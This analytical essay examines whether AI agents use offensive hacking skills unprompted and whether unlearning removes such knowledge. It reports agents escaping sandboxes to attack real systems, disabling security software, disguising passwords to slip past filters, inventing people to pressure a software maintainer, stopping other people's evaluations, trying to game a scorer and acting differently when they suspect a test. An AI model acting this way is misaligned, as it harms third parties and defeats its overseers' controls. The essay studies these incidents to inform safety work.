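A score can also be too high because of contamination, where the model's training data included the test's solutions. This is a particular risk for capture-the-flag tasks because competitors publish many write-ups. Complete solutions to ExploitGym's tasks are not widely available, and the judge is supposed to reject an attack that merely reproduces a published one. Zero Energy was new when the Astra models attempted it, so they are very unlikely to have trained on its solution.

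Evaluators can look for contamination by rebuilding a test from material too recent for the model to have read. noze reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on another benchmark, ExploitBench, but 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. Some of this gap may come from memorization. But OpenAI rebuilt the test because the old one no longer distinguished between models, so the new flaws may also be harder.

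In studying whether offensive security knowledge surfaces, a memorized attack still counts. It will work on any machine whose owner has not fixed the flaw, whether the agent remembered it or worked it out. Contamination is a more serious problem for measuring how well a model would do against a system it has never read about.

### What the tests leave open about surfacing

WMDP measures security knowledge through direct questions, and in the other tests the agent is instructed to attack. Surfacing is by definition unrequested, so these tests provide only indirect evidence of it.

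An agent cannot use a skill it doesn't have, so its ability is an upper limit on what could surface. But a test score is usually a lower limit on ability. Thesis9 reports that the institute describes its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". A low score is therefore evidence that little could surface only if the testers worked hard to elicit the skill and gave the agent enough time.

The tests also measure skills far beyond those used in most reported cases. An agent that fails every ExploitGym task might still probe a network or open an outbound tunnel. Scores on the hardest tests are more relevant to how far an unrequested attack could get than to whether an agent would attempt one. In OpenAI's spreadsheet case, the agent attacked an internal service and failed, but a more skilled agent might have succeeded.

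These tests don't measure how often a model attempts intrusions without being asked. GPT-6.2 Astra completed an intrusion in all 12 attempts when the institute asked it to. That result is equally compatible with the model never attempting one during ordinary coding work and with it attempting one once per thousand episodes. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to give it ordinary work and count its intrusion attempts.

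### Testing whether knowledge is gone

Multiple-choice questions can show that an attempt to remove offensive knowledge from a model failed, but they cannot confirm that it succeeded. A model that still answers most of them correctly clearly retains the facts. If its score falls to 25%, the level of guessing, it might have only stopped answering questions in that format and still be able to use the knowledge at a command line.

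Even if an agent no longer knows the facts, it may be able to find them or work them out. Many computers come with manuals for their software, and an agent can try a command and read the error message. An agent that programs well can also work out some attacks from the source code. A model can't do any of this when answering multiple-choice questions.

A convincing test would have the model attempt practical tasks before and after removal, with strong elicitation both times. The tasks have to match the model's ability. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* used models of about 1.3 and 7 billion parameters. The much stronger GLM-5.1 solved only 4 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, so these small models would probably score zero on it even before removal, leaving no drop to detect. Capture-the-flag tasks that start at beginner level would suit them better. ExploitGym and the institute's ranges are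 suitable for frontier models.

Tests should also allow many attempts at each task. If removing offensive knowledge cuts a model's success rate on a task from 50% to 1%, a single attempt will usually fail and the skill will seem to be gone, but the model still has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. Researchers should also give the model ordinary programming tasks, since a model that can no longer write working code would fail the security tasks too.

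## Ability compared with the tendency to use it

A model's ability is what it can do when it tries, and its tendency is how often it does it unasked. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 intrusions in 12 attempts measure only its ability. The two quantities combine in a simple way:

expected intrusions = N × t × a

Here N is the number of episodes of ordinary work, t is the share of episodes in which the agent attempts an intrusion unasked, and a is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose an agent works through 100,000 episodes, attempts an intrusion in 1% of them, and succeeds half the time. That gives 500 intrusions. Halving the agent's ability would reduce the number to 250, while cutting its tendency by a factor of 100 would reduce it to 5. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

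The formula treats t as a single number, but the same model can have very different tendencies depending on its task, instructions, tools and time. It also ignores severity, which can be high even when incidents are rare and low even when they are frequent. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) grades incidents by overreach, meaning how far an agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope.

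A model can overreach without offensive skill. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes a case in which a researcher asked an early version of that model to stop one evaluation. The model stopped all similar evaluations, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. A model that ignores limits like this could do more damage if it also knew how to break into computer systems.

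### Irregular's simulated company

Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* (March 2026) reports the best-known experiments on unrequested hacking during office work. The company built a network of working servers and applications for a fictional firm, MegaCorp, and gave routine jobs to agents based on publicly available frontier models. The agents' standing instructions contained no request for an attack and no reference to security. The agents met an obstacle in each job, and some of them attacked it.

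| Agents' job | What the user wanted | Obstacle | What some agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research in an internal wiki | A fact from a restricted report | The agents had no permission to open the report | Exploited a flaw to gain administrator access and read it |
| Backups on a file server | A download, which was really malicious software | Security software blocked it | Used an administrator's password they had found to turn off the security software |
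| Writing social media posts | A post that included login details | A filter blocked posts containing passwords | Disguised the password so that the filter missed it |

The wiki case comes closest to offensive knowledge surfacing unprompted, because the user only wanted to know when the chief executive would step down and who would take over. However, the agent that first met the obstacle reported it and apologized. It attacked only after its supervising agent rejected this answer and ordered it to exploit any weakness it could find. No person gave that order, but the supervising agent had instructions to be ruthless about requirements, to have other agents work around obstacles creatively, and not to "take no for an answer."

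The agents in the wiki job were blocked because they lacked permission, and the language of their instructions discouraged giving up and left them no acceptable way to report the problem. This kind of language may be standard practice, as Irregular believes, among developers who want agents to finish their work.

In the other two cases, the user was malicious. The user who requested the download knew what the file was, and the backup agent had instructions not to accept errors for any reason. The user who requested the social media post falsely claimed that management had approved it and that the company would lose money if details were missing. Irregular states in its shorter summary that no adversarial prompting was involved, which is hard to reconcile with the social media case. But neither user asked the agents to defeat a security measure.

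Agents usually refused to continue in both of these cases. The summary reports offensive behaviour in "a meaningful fraction of runs", but neither version gives the number of runs, the rate or the names of the models. Agents with the same knowledge and instructions attacked in some runs and stopped in others, so knowing how to attack was not enough to make them do it.

Irregular suggests four contributing factors: unrestricted tools such as a command line, instructions that urge persistence, obstacles or cues related to security, and agents that urge each other on. These are plausible, but Irregular reports no runs that removed one factor and kept the others. An obvious first test would be to repeat the wiki experiment without the instruction not to accept "no".

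Irregular also has a commercial interest in the result, since it works with AI labs and concludes that traditional security products are not enough to protect businesses that use agents. This is a good reason to want the missing numbers. But the company published the full prompts and long extracts from the agents' work, so readers can see how strongly the agents were urged.

Irregular also mentions two cases from outside its experiments. In the first, described in a Reddit post, a password prompt stopped a coding agent that was trying to shut down a web server in February 2026, and the agent found another route to administrator rights. In the second, from an Anthropic document, a model collected login tokens from its environment, including one it knew belonged to another user. If these accounts are accurate, the cases are closer to surfacing than most of the MegaCorp cases, since the agents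 were doing routine work and no malicious user was involved.

### Small changes in wording

Less forceful instructions than Irregular's can also affect what an agent does. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with harmless tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work. They used a language model to choose a harm that could plausibly occur during each task and to change the instructions slightly to make that harm more likely. The changed instructions had to remain realistic and harmless. The researchers then ran the agent, looked at what it did, and revised the wording.

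In one example, an agent that had to set up an account with limited rights changed the login settings for the whole machine, making every account less secure. With Claude 4.5 Haiku, the method produced harmful behaviour from up to 72.5% of its starting points on operating system tasks and 60.8% on tasks involving several applications. Many of the successful wordings also worked on other companies' agents.

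These percentages are much higher than the rate would be in ordinary use, because the method searches for wording that makes the agent fail. They do show that a user could change an agent's behaviour considerably without meaning to. Jones and colleagues exclude simple slips, such as clicking the wrong button, and count only coordinated action towards a harmful result. But they include harm that results from misreading the user's intentions, and an agent that weakens a machine's settings because it misunderstood a request has not broken into the machine. The results are therefore better evidence about unsafe behaviour in general than about surfacing.

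### Agents that attacked more than their target

In two incidents in July 2026, people asked agents to attack a test system, and the agents went on to attack real systems that nobody had asked them to touch. This unrequested use of offensive skills makes the incidents relevant, but neither is a clear case of surfacing because the tasks already called for those skills.

The first was the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, with the usual safety filters off, in sandboxes that were meant to have no internet access. Agents got online through the software-package service that the agent in the spreadsheet case had attacked. They then used login credentials people had exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to gain administrator rights and copy private code and data. This went on from July 11 to 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19 and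 linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

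OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were no more than about 3.5% of the total. But of 533 agents that had been on the message board for several hours, more than 90% joined the attack. Some of this difference is due to selection, because agents often found the board while already looking for a way to cheat. The rest may be due to other agents, which offered newcomers tools, credentials and assignments.

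METR's analysis of 100 agents that joined the intrusion at its busiest time suggests that about 30% mainly wanted to steal the answers to the test, which is the motive news reports often give, while about 60% mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked. The agents could already generate the strings they had to submit, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI was not running that check, so the agents could have earned a full score without attacking anyone. The percentages are rough because METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the motives and did not have time to inspect the results closely.

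OpenAI identified two conditions that made agents more likely to take part in the message board and the intrusion. One was having a task they could not solve. The 198 unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those discussed on the board. METR cites an estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. This is higher than 22%, but the two figures could both be right because OpenAI's scoring also accepted solutions that used other flaws.

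Participation in the board also rose with the amount of reasoning that OpenAI allowed an agent to do. This could be because agents that reason for longer have more time to come across the board, not because reasoning makes them more inclined to break rules. An agent with a 0.5% chance per hour of finding and joining the board would do so in about 21% of 48-hour episodes. A tendency that looks negligible in short tests can therefore matter in long ones.

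The second incident occurred while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organizations in ten of these runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

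Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online for others, and later agents found and used them. This probably raised the count.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and had the developers' filters switched off. It had also set up some prompts incorrectly, so agents believed they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. This helps explain the behaviour, but it also occurred in some runs where agents had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

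### Whether the agents simply did as they were told

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" can hide the human decisions that made these incidents possible. Oliver Buckley, a professor of cyber security, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident* that the model had not gone rogue "in the sci-fi sense". In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blamed the incident on the company's neglect of basic engineering practices.

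The objection is strongest for the AISI incident, where the agents had a hacking challenge, an open internet connection and no specific instruction to avoid other people's systems. Even so, few people would take permission to attack a practice network as permission to deceive a volunteer software maintainer.

It is weaker for Hugging Face. The agents had instructions to use one particular flaw in one target, with the claim that any other approach would fail. Many agents wrote that the attack was out of scope. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another recognized the activity as malicious and did not take part. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

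Irregular's wiki experiment is a better test because no person asked for hacking. Mitchell's objection does not literally apply to it, but a modified version does, which is that the developers told a system to succeed whatever happened, and it did. OpenAI does not report any urgent instructions in the spreadsheet case, but being rewarded for finishing tasks during training could have had a similar effect.

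So the requests explain only some of the behaviour. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Scientific American that agents from several developers had repeatedly taken unauthorized routes that looked useful, even though the companies had strong financial incentives to prevent this. That is compatible with Khlaaf's criticism, because a model can tend to exceed its instructions and its developer can still be at fault for giving it the opportunity.

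### Lowering the tendency without removing the knowledge

After the intrusion, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. It then compared the simple prompts used in research with the system prompt (standing instructions) and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) from its public products. OpenAI's production prompt for coding agents encourages them to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

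In preliminary experiments, changing the prompt and harness reduced the rate of such compromises by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. These changes do not alter the model itself, so its knowledge of hacking was the same in both conditions. This is the clearest available evidence that a model's tendency to use an ability can change while the ability stays the same.

OpenAI does not give the starting rate or the number of runs behind this result. It would take about 3,000 runs without a compromise to establish a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. OpenAI also attributes the improvement to the ChatGPT harness in one place and the Codex harness in another, and it changed the prompt and the harness together. If the production harness gave agents fewer tools or less time, part of the drop could be due to reduced opportunity.

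One possible reason the production prompt worked so well after the agents had ignored their original instructions is that it addresses conduct more generally, while ExploitGym's instructions described what would count as a valid solution. An agent acting mainly to pass may treat a rule about scoring as another obstacle. Irregular is sceptical of relying on prompts and warns that adding a phrase like "be creative but not malicious" is not a dependable solution, but it does not report testing such a prompt.

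A system prompt also works only while it is present, and anyone who runs an open model can delete it. Evaluators often use a minimal one. Training can build restraint into the model itself, which ROME's developers attempted with demonstrations of safe behaviour. The demonstrations aimed to teach the model how to use its knowledge, not to remove any of it. Whether they worked is unknown, because there are no rates of unsafe behaviour from before and after the training.

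Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5, the model behind most of the actions in the AISI incident, did so in 39% of scenarios. The rate was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, November 2026).

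The rate for Mythos 5.2 is less than a twelfth of that for Mythos 5, although the newer model is better at finding security flaws. That would be very unlikely if tendency simply followed from ability. But many things may have changed between the two models, so the comparison cannot show which part of the training made the difference. The problem also persists. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files it was not supposed to reach, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity.

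### When a model suspects a test

Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, according to the same Help Net Security article, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

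If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its measured tendency will be too low. The overall rate is:

t = s × t₁ + (1 − s) × t₀

Here s is the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, t₁ is its tendency in those runs, and t₀ is its tendency in the others. Suppose that s is 96% and the overall rate is 3.1%. If suspicion made no difference, t₀ would also be 3.1%. In the most extreme case, where every incident came from the 4% of runs without suspicion, t₀ would be about 78%. There is no evidence that the true figure is close to that high, and the 96% and 3.1% come from different tests. The calculation shows only that a low overall rate puts a loose limit on t₀ when the model suspects a test in nearly every run.

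Suspicion can also raise the measured rate, because a model that thinks a network is imaginary has less reason to hold back. AISI could not determine how far its agents believed that they were in a fictional scenario. Anthropic found a related problem when it reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs in July 2026. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news aggregator, Claude models had reached real systems belonging to three organizations in six of the runs. The prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error in the test environment, which TechFeed says Irregular operated, had left a connection open. The models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. One of them, Opus 4.7, continued after recognizing that it had probably reached a real system.

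Records of ordinary use would avoid much of this difficulty, since most ordinary tasks don't look like tests. Individual reports such as the one on Reddit can't be used to estimate a rate, because nobody knows how many similar sessions passed without incident. A developer could estimate the rate by searching a random sample of routine sessions for unrequested intrusion attempts and publishing the number of attempts found and the number of sessions searched.

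## Unlearning: removing the knowledge after pretraining

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge, whereas prompts and safety training aim to change how an agent uses its knowledge. An agent without offensive security knowledge could face the same broken tools and rewards but have much less to try.

Researchers usually start with a forget set, which contains text examples of the unwanted knowledge, and a retain set, which contains text examples of what the model should still know. They then train the model further, aiming to lower its performance on the subject of the forget set while keeping its performance on everything else.

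Interest in unlearning grew out of privacy law, where the task is to remove particular records, such as one person's data, and the forget set contains all of them. Offensive security knowledge appears in millions of documents, so a forget set can only contain a sample of it, and the method has to generalize to the rest of the model's training data on the subject.

### How RMU works

The best-known method for removing hazardous knowledge is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published in 2024 together with their multiple-choice test, WMDP. Researchers now use RMU mainly as a baseline for newer methods, but it has been tested independently more than most, including in some tests on cybersecurity.

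A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU trains the model to scramble its activations on hazardous text and leave them alone on other text. It does this by minimizing a loss with two parts:

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

L_forget = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over tokens t in the forget set

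L_retain = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over tokens t in the retain set

Here h(t) stands for the activations of the model being trained at one chosen layer, and h₀(t) for the original model's activations at the same layer. The double bars with the small 2 mean squared distance. The vector u is a fixed random direction of length 1, c sets how far to push in that direction, and α sets the weight of the retain part.

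The forget part pulls the activations of every hazardous token towards the same point, c·u, which is unrelated to the token's meaning. The activations also become much larger than normal, and later layers can't process them properly. An earlier version of the method steered activations towards those of a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues then found that the increase in size made the method work, so any random direction would do.

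The retain part penalizes changes in the model's activations on ordinary text. Its weight, α, was 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, so training penalized a shift in activations on ordinary text 1,200 times as heavily as an equally large distance from the target activations on hazardous text.

RMU adjusts only three neighbouring layers, out of 32 in Zephyr. The other 29 keep their original weights, which is an early reason to doubt that the method deletes much. The result is also quite crude. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) observed in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that an RMU model writes gibberish when it detects hazardous material in a prompt.

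For cybersecurity, the forget set came from GitHub. Li and colleagues searched for passages on offensive topics and had a language model keep only those with detailed procedures. The retain set was text from Wikipedia. They had also collected passages on subjects such as databases and operating systems, but RMU worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set, because training on similar text restored some of the knowledge. As a result, the training did not specifically protect the model's knowledge of related computing subjects.

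### RMU's scores

The table gives accuracy before and after RMU removed biology and cybersecurity knowledge from three models. MMLU tests general knowledge in 57 subjects, two of which have their own columns. Guessing would score 25% in every column.

| Model | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU, all subjects | College computer science | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 50% → 49% | 65% → 45% |
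| Yi-34B | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 63% → 57% | 84% → 46% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 64% → 67% | 80% → 58% |

This was a clear improvement on earlier methods. The best of the three alternatives Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr lowered the cybersecurity score only to 35.0%, and it also reduced the MMLU score by 17 points.

The changes in college computer science could be chance, since the subject has only about 100 questions, but the losses in computer security are too large for that. Zephyr's computer security score, corrected for guessing, fell from about 53% to about 27%. So RMU removed roughly half of the model's ordinary security knowledge along with the hazardous part.

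By the same calculation, Zephyr had the knowledge to answer only about a quarter of the WMDP cybersecurity questions before unlearning, and about 4% after RMU. It is hard to predict from this how RMU would affect a current frontier agent, which has far more of this knowledge to remove.

Li and colleagues were more hopeful about unlearning in biology than in cybersecurity, because some biological knowledge is mainly offensive and a model could lose it and remain almost as useful, whereas most cybersecurity knowledge is dual-use. For cybersecurity, they suggested giving most users the unlearned model and keeping the original for approved security professionals.

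### Newer methods

Later methods have improved on these scores. The method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reduced both biology and cybersecurity accuracy more than RMU did on Zephyr and on a smaller model, Phi-1.5B, with slightly higher MMLU scores. But RMU had already reduced Zephyr's cybersecurity accuracy to 28.2%, about three points above guessing, so there was little room for improvement on that test.

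*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 13 unlearning methods for agents, distinguishes methods that alter a model's weights from those that leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model runs, for example by editing its activations. Altering the weights can damage general ability, while intervening at run time preserves it but may leave the knowledge in the model. Anyone who downloads an open model can also remove a run-time intervention.

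Some researchers now use RL for unlearning. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026), a judge model rewarded readable answers that did not disclose a particular algorithm. The researchers then gave the trained model hints to test whether it could rediscover the algorithm. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) criticizes most such methods for giving every token in an answer the same reward, which does not identify the tokens that carry the knowledge.

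A reward like this also depends only on what the model writes, so a model that has lost the algorithm would get the same score as one that has learned to leave it out of its answers.

### Erasing and hiding

When Li and colleagues announced the first version of their method, they wrote that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge from a model "altogether". They had some evidence, since the linear probes (simple classifiers) they trained to read the right answers from an RMU model's activations did only slightly better than guessing.

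When Li and colleagues trained an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set again, its score recovered. They considered this outside the scope of their work because a company that keeps its model's weights private can apply unlearning just before release. They acknowledged that the method does not protect open models from such retraining.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of erasure. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization began in 1948, and imagine another that trained in a world where the date was 1949. If unlearning erased the date, there would be no predictable difference between the two models' weights afterwards. In symbols:

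I( U(θ) ; Y ) = 0

Y is the correct answer, θ is the weights after training, and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. If it is above zero, the weights still contain some trace of the answer after unlearning, even if the model never outputs it.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so researchers mostly test relearning, which is the return of unlearned or filtered knowledge after further training. A model that has lost the knowledge should need about as much training to learn it as a model that never had it, while a model in which the knowledge is only hidden should need much less.

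*Lost but not erased* (2026) illustrates the test with speech models. One model was trained on German speech and then only on French. When the researchers resumed training on German, it learned the language faster than models with no earlier German training. It lost this advantage when they replaced its earliest layers, which suggests that those layers had kept traces of German through the French training.

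### How quickly the knowledge returns

Łucki and colleagues applied the test to RMU and to NPO, which trains a model to make hazardous answers less likely. For comparison, they also used DPO, a common training method, to teach a model to refuse hazardous questions without trying to remove its knowledge. They then gave each model a very small amount of further training. The table shows some of the results on WMDP.

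| Method and subject | Further training | Before unlearning or refusal training | Afterwards | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, biology | Ten examples from the retain set | 64.4% | 29.9% | 61.6% |
| RMU, cybersecurity | Five examples from the forget set | 42.6% | 27.7% | 41.7% |
| NPO, cybersecurity | Five examples from the forget set | 42.6% | 32.7% | 40.0% |
| DPO, cybersecurity | Five examples from the forget set | 42.6% | 33.5% | 40.0% |

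Five passages can't contain the answers to the 1,987 cybersecurity questions, so nearly all of the recovered knowledge must have been in the model already. The ten biology examples came from text chosen to exclude the hazardous material. Refusal training was about as easy to undo as unlearning, and Łucki and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning methods, like refusal training, mostly obscure knowledge. They also recovered much of the knowledge without changing the model's weights.

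The main results concern biology because the cybersecurity scores had less room to fall. RMU lowered the model's score by 34 points on biology but only 15 on cybersecurity, and the smaller drop makes the share recovered harder to measure. The cybersecurity results are still consistent with the biology results.

A weakness of relearning tests is that the further training may teach the answers again. To avoid this, Deeb and Roger assembled facts that can't be inferred from each other, such as the years of unrelated events, and had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model unlearn all of them. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest.

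After retraining, the unlearned models were at least 88% as accurate on the remaining facts as the original model given the same retraining. The retraining could not have restored these facts if they were gone. The result held for RMU and two other methods, and for historical dates, general knowledge and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions.

The 88% figure slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because a model can score 25% by guessing. If the original model scored 60%, an unlearned model at 88% of that would score about 53%, which keeps about 79% of the original's margin over guessing.

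Deeb and Roger also tested stronger unlearning to see whether preserving the model's other knowledge had limited its effect. Even when they let accuracy on the retained material fall to 25%, retraining recovered much of what the model was supposed to have forgotten.

Knowledge the model learned in fine-tuning was easier to remove. When Deeb and Roger taught the model random birthdays and then had it unlearn them, two of the three methods kept recovery below 35%, but RMU did not. Many unlearning studies use invented facts of this kind, so they may overstate how well a method would work on knowledge from pretraining, which includes most offensive security knowledge.

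The experiment covers only facts. Deeb and Roger note that they could not test a skill such as coding this way, since practising one part of it helps with the others. Some offensive knowledge consists of separate facts, like the name of a tool, but much of it is closer to a skill.

Later work has found the same general pattern. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) states that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo existing attempts to make open models resist tampering. It quotes earlier researchers who compared the effect of fine-tuning to a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) applied RMU to models pretrained on data with most of the medical text removed. This raised the amount of medical text needed to restore the knowledge by only 34% to 47%, far less than suppressing the knowledge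 during pretraining did.

### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

A model can behave as if it had never learned something and still have the knowledge in its weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* with small models of 100 million parameters. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were nearly identical in both languages.

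When Lee and colleagues trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. They also trained a randomly initialized model to imitate the English-only model, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Imitation had changed the bilingual model's behavior without removing its knowledge of Korean, which the randomly initialized model never had. They found the same pattern when the unwanted skill was multiplication and division.

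One possible remedy is distillation, which trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Lee and colleagues applied unlearning to a teacher and then distilled it into a fresh student. The student learned the skills still present in the teacher's outputs but little of what unlearning had suppressed. With all three unlearning methods they tried, including RMU, the students relearned the unwanted skill more slowly than their teachers, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen the material.

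How well distillation works depends on how well the teacher has unlearned. RMU left the teacher with only 62% accuracy on the addition and subtraction it was meant to keep, compared with 80% for another method, and distillation helped less with the RMU teacher.

Training a student from scratch is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a partial version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

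θ_new = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + α β N

The θ terms are sets of weights, N is random noise, and β sets how strong the noise is. This α is unrelated to the one in RMU. It ranges from 0, which leaves the model unchanged, to 1, which replaces the old weights completely. More damage requires more repair but makes the knowledge harder to recover. At UNDO's strongest setting, the treated model resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and UNDO used 60% to 80% of the compute that retraining needed.

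That would still be very expensive for a frontier model. But developers often distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones anyway, and their main extra expense would be applying unlearning to the teacher model first. Lee and colleagues also report that UNDO made unlearning more robust on WMDP.

ROME learned to use tools partly from recordings of stronger models, and a student model without offensive security knowledge would need similar training to become an agent. If the recordings came from a model that still had that knowledge, they could bring some of it back.

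Later experiments support the distinction between a model that never had a skill and one that only appears to have lost it. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained small models on chess games and studied how they learned to reply legally to a check. Some models had never trained on such replies, while others had learned the skill and then lost it, either through unlearning or because the examples stopped. From the same starting level, the models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times as much data to acquire it as the others needed to relearn it.

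The difference was smaller for grammar. On subject–verb agreement in web text, models that had never been taught the skill directly needed between 0.8 and 2.7 times as much data to learn it as models from which it had been removed, but the latter still had more of the skill to begin with. Marosi and Antal also found that models with better general ability acquire a missing skill more easily, so even a student model that was never taught a skill directly might soon learn it if it is otherwise very capable.

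### Whether RL on other tasks restores the knowledge

No published experiment appears to have removed security knowledge from a model, trained the model by RL on unrelated tasks, and checked whether the knowledge came back. The closest evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning.

*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a small project from a BlueDot Impact programme, tested six versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each made to unlearn hazardous biology by a different method. The author fine-tuned all six on school mathematics problems, which contain no biology. Before unlearning, the original model scored 73.2% on WMDP's biology questions.

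| Unlearning method | WMDP biology, before and after mathematics training | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% → 69.5% | 62.5% → 59.2% |
| ILU-RMU, a variant of RMU | 34.0% → 57.8% | 65.3% → 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% → 49.3% | 54.6% → 52.8% |
| NPO-ILU, a variant of NPO | 27.2% → 44.3% | 54.7% → 57.1% |
| GradDiff | 26.4% → 54.1% | 24.9% → 54.7% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% → 40.4% | 47.3% → 41.1% |

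Mathematics training undid about 92% of RMU's unlearning. The results for some other methods are harder to interpret. GradDiff had reduced the model to guessing on MMLU as well, so the training may only have repaired general damage to the model. Both NPO models wrote incoherent text even when they chose the right option.

A recovered score can also overstate how much knowledge was recovered. In a related experiment on the two RMU models, the author read the models' explanations for answers that had changed after an attempt at recovery, and only 40% to 47% supported the right answer. However, the figure was only 60% to 63% for questions the models had answered correctly all along, so much of the incoherence was there before the recovery. A smaller check after the mathematics training found a similar pattern.

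IDK-AP held up best, but it also stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. The original model refused 98% of a set of such requests, and the IDK-AP version refused none. Unlearning can therefore lower a model's ability in one subject while making it less likely to refuse harmful requests in general. An agent trained from such a model could have fewer offensive skills but be more likely to use the ones that remain.

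The chess experiments are further evidence that an unlearned skill can return without any examples of it. Marosi and Antal resumed ordinary training on chess but left out every reply to check. Within 12 training steps, models that had unlearned the skill put 81% to 91% of the relevant probability on legal replies. For models that had never trained on it, that probability changed by less than three percentage points. But the rest of chess is closely related to replying to check, so this is a weaker test of unrelated training than the mathematics experiment.

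RL might restore less of the unlearned knowledge than supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning pushes the model towards every token of someone else's text, whereas RL only adjusts how likely the model's own outputs are. If developers penalize drift from the starting model, that could also leave the scrambling from unlearning in place.

An offensive action might also become too rare for RL to reinforce. Suppose unlearning cut the chance of an offensive action from one in 10,000 episodes to one in 10 million. In a run of 1,700 tasks with eight attempts at each, the action would almost certainly never appear. In a run of a million tasks with eight attempts at each, it would have a 55% chance of appearing at least once. (These rates are only illustrative, since nobody has measured how unlearning affects them.)

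But there are reasons to expect RL to restore more. Agents in training constantly read about permissions, network settings and error logs. RMU lowers performance on ordinary computer security, which suggests that its scrambling reaches some of this material. An agent that writes gibberish whenever it reads a network error will fail tasks it could otherwise complete. RL would then reward any change that weakens the scrambling, and the offensive knowledge could return along with the ordinary knowledge, even if no episode involved an attack.

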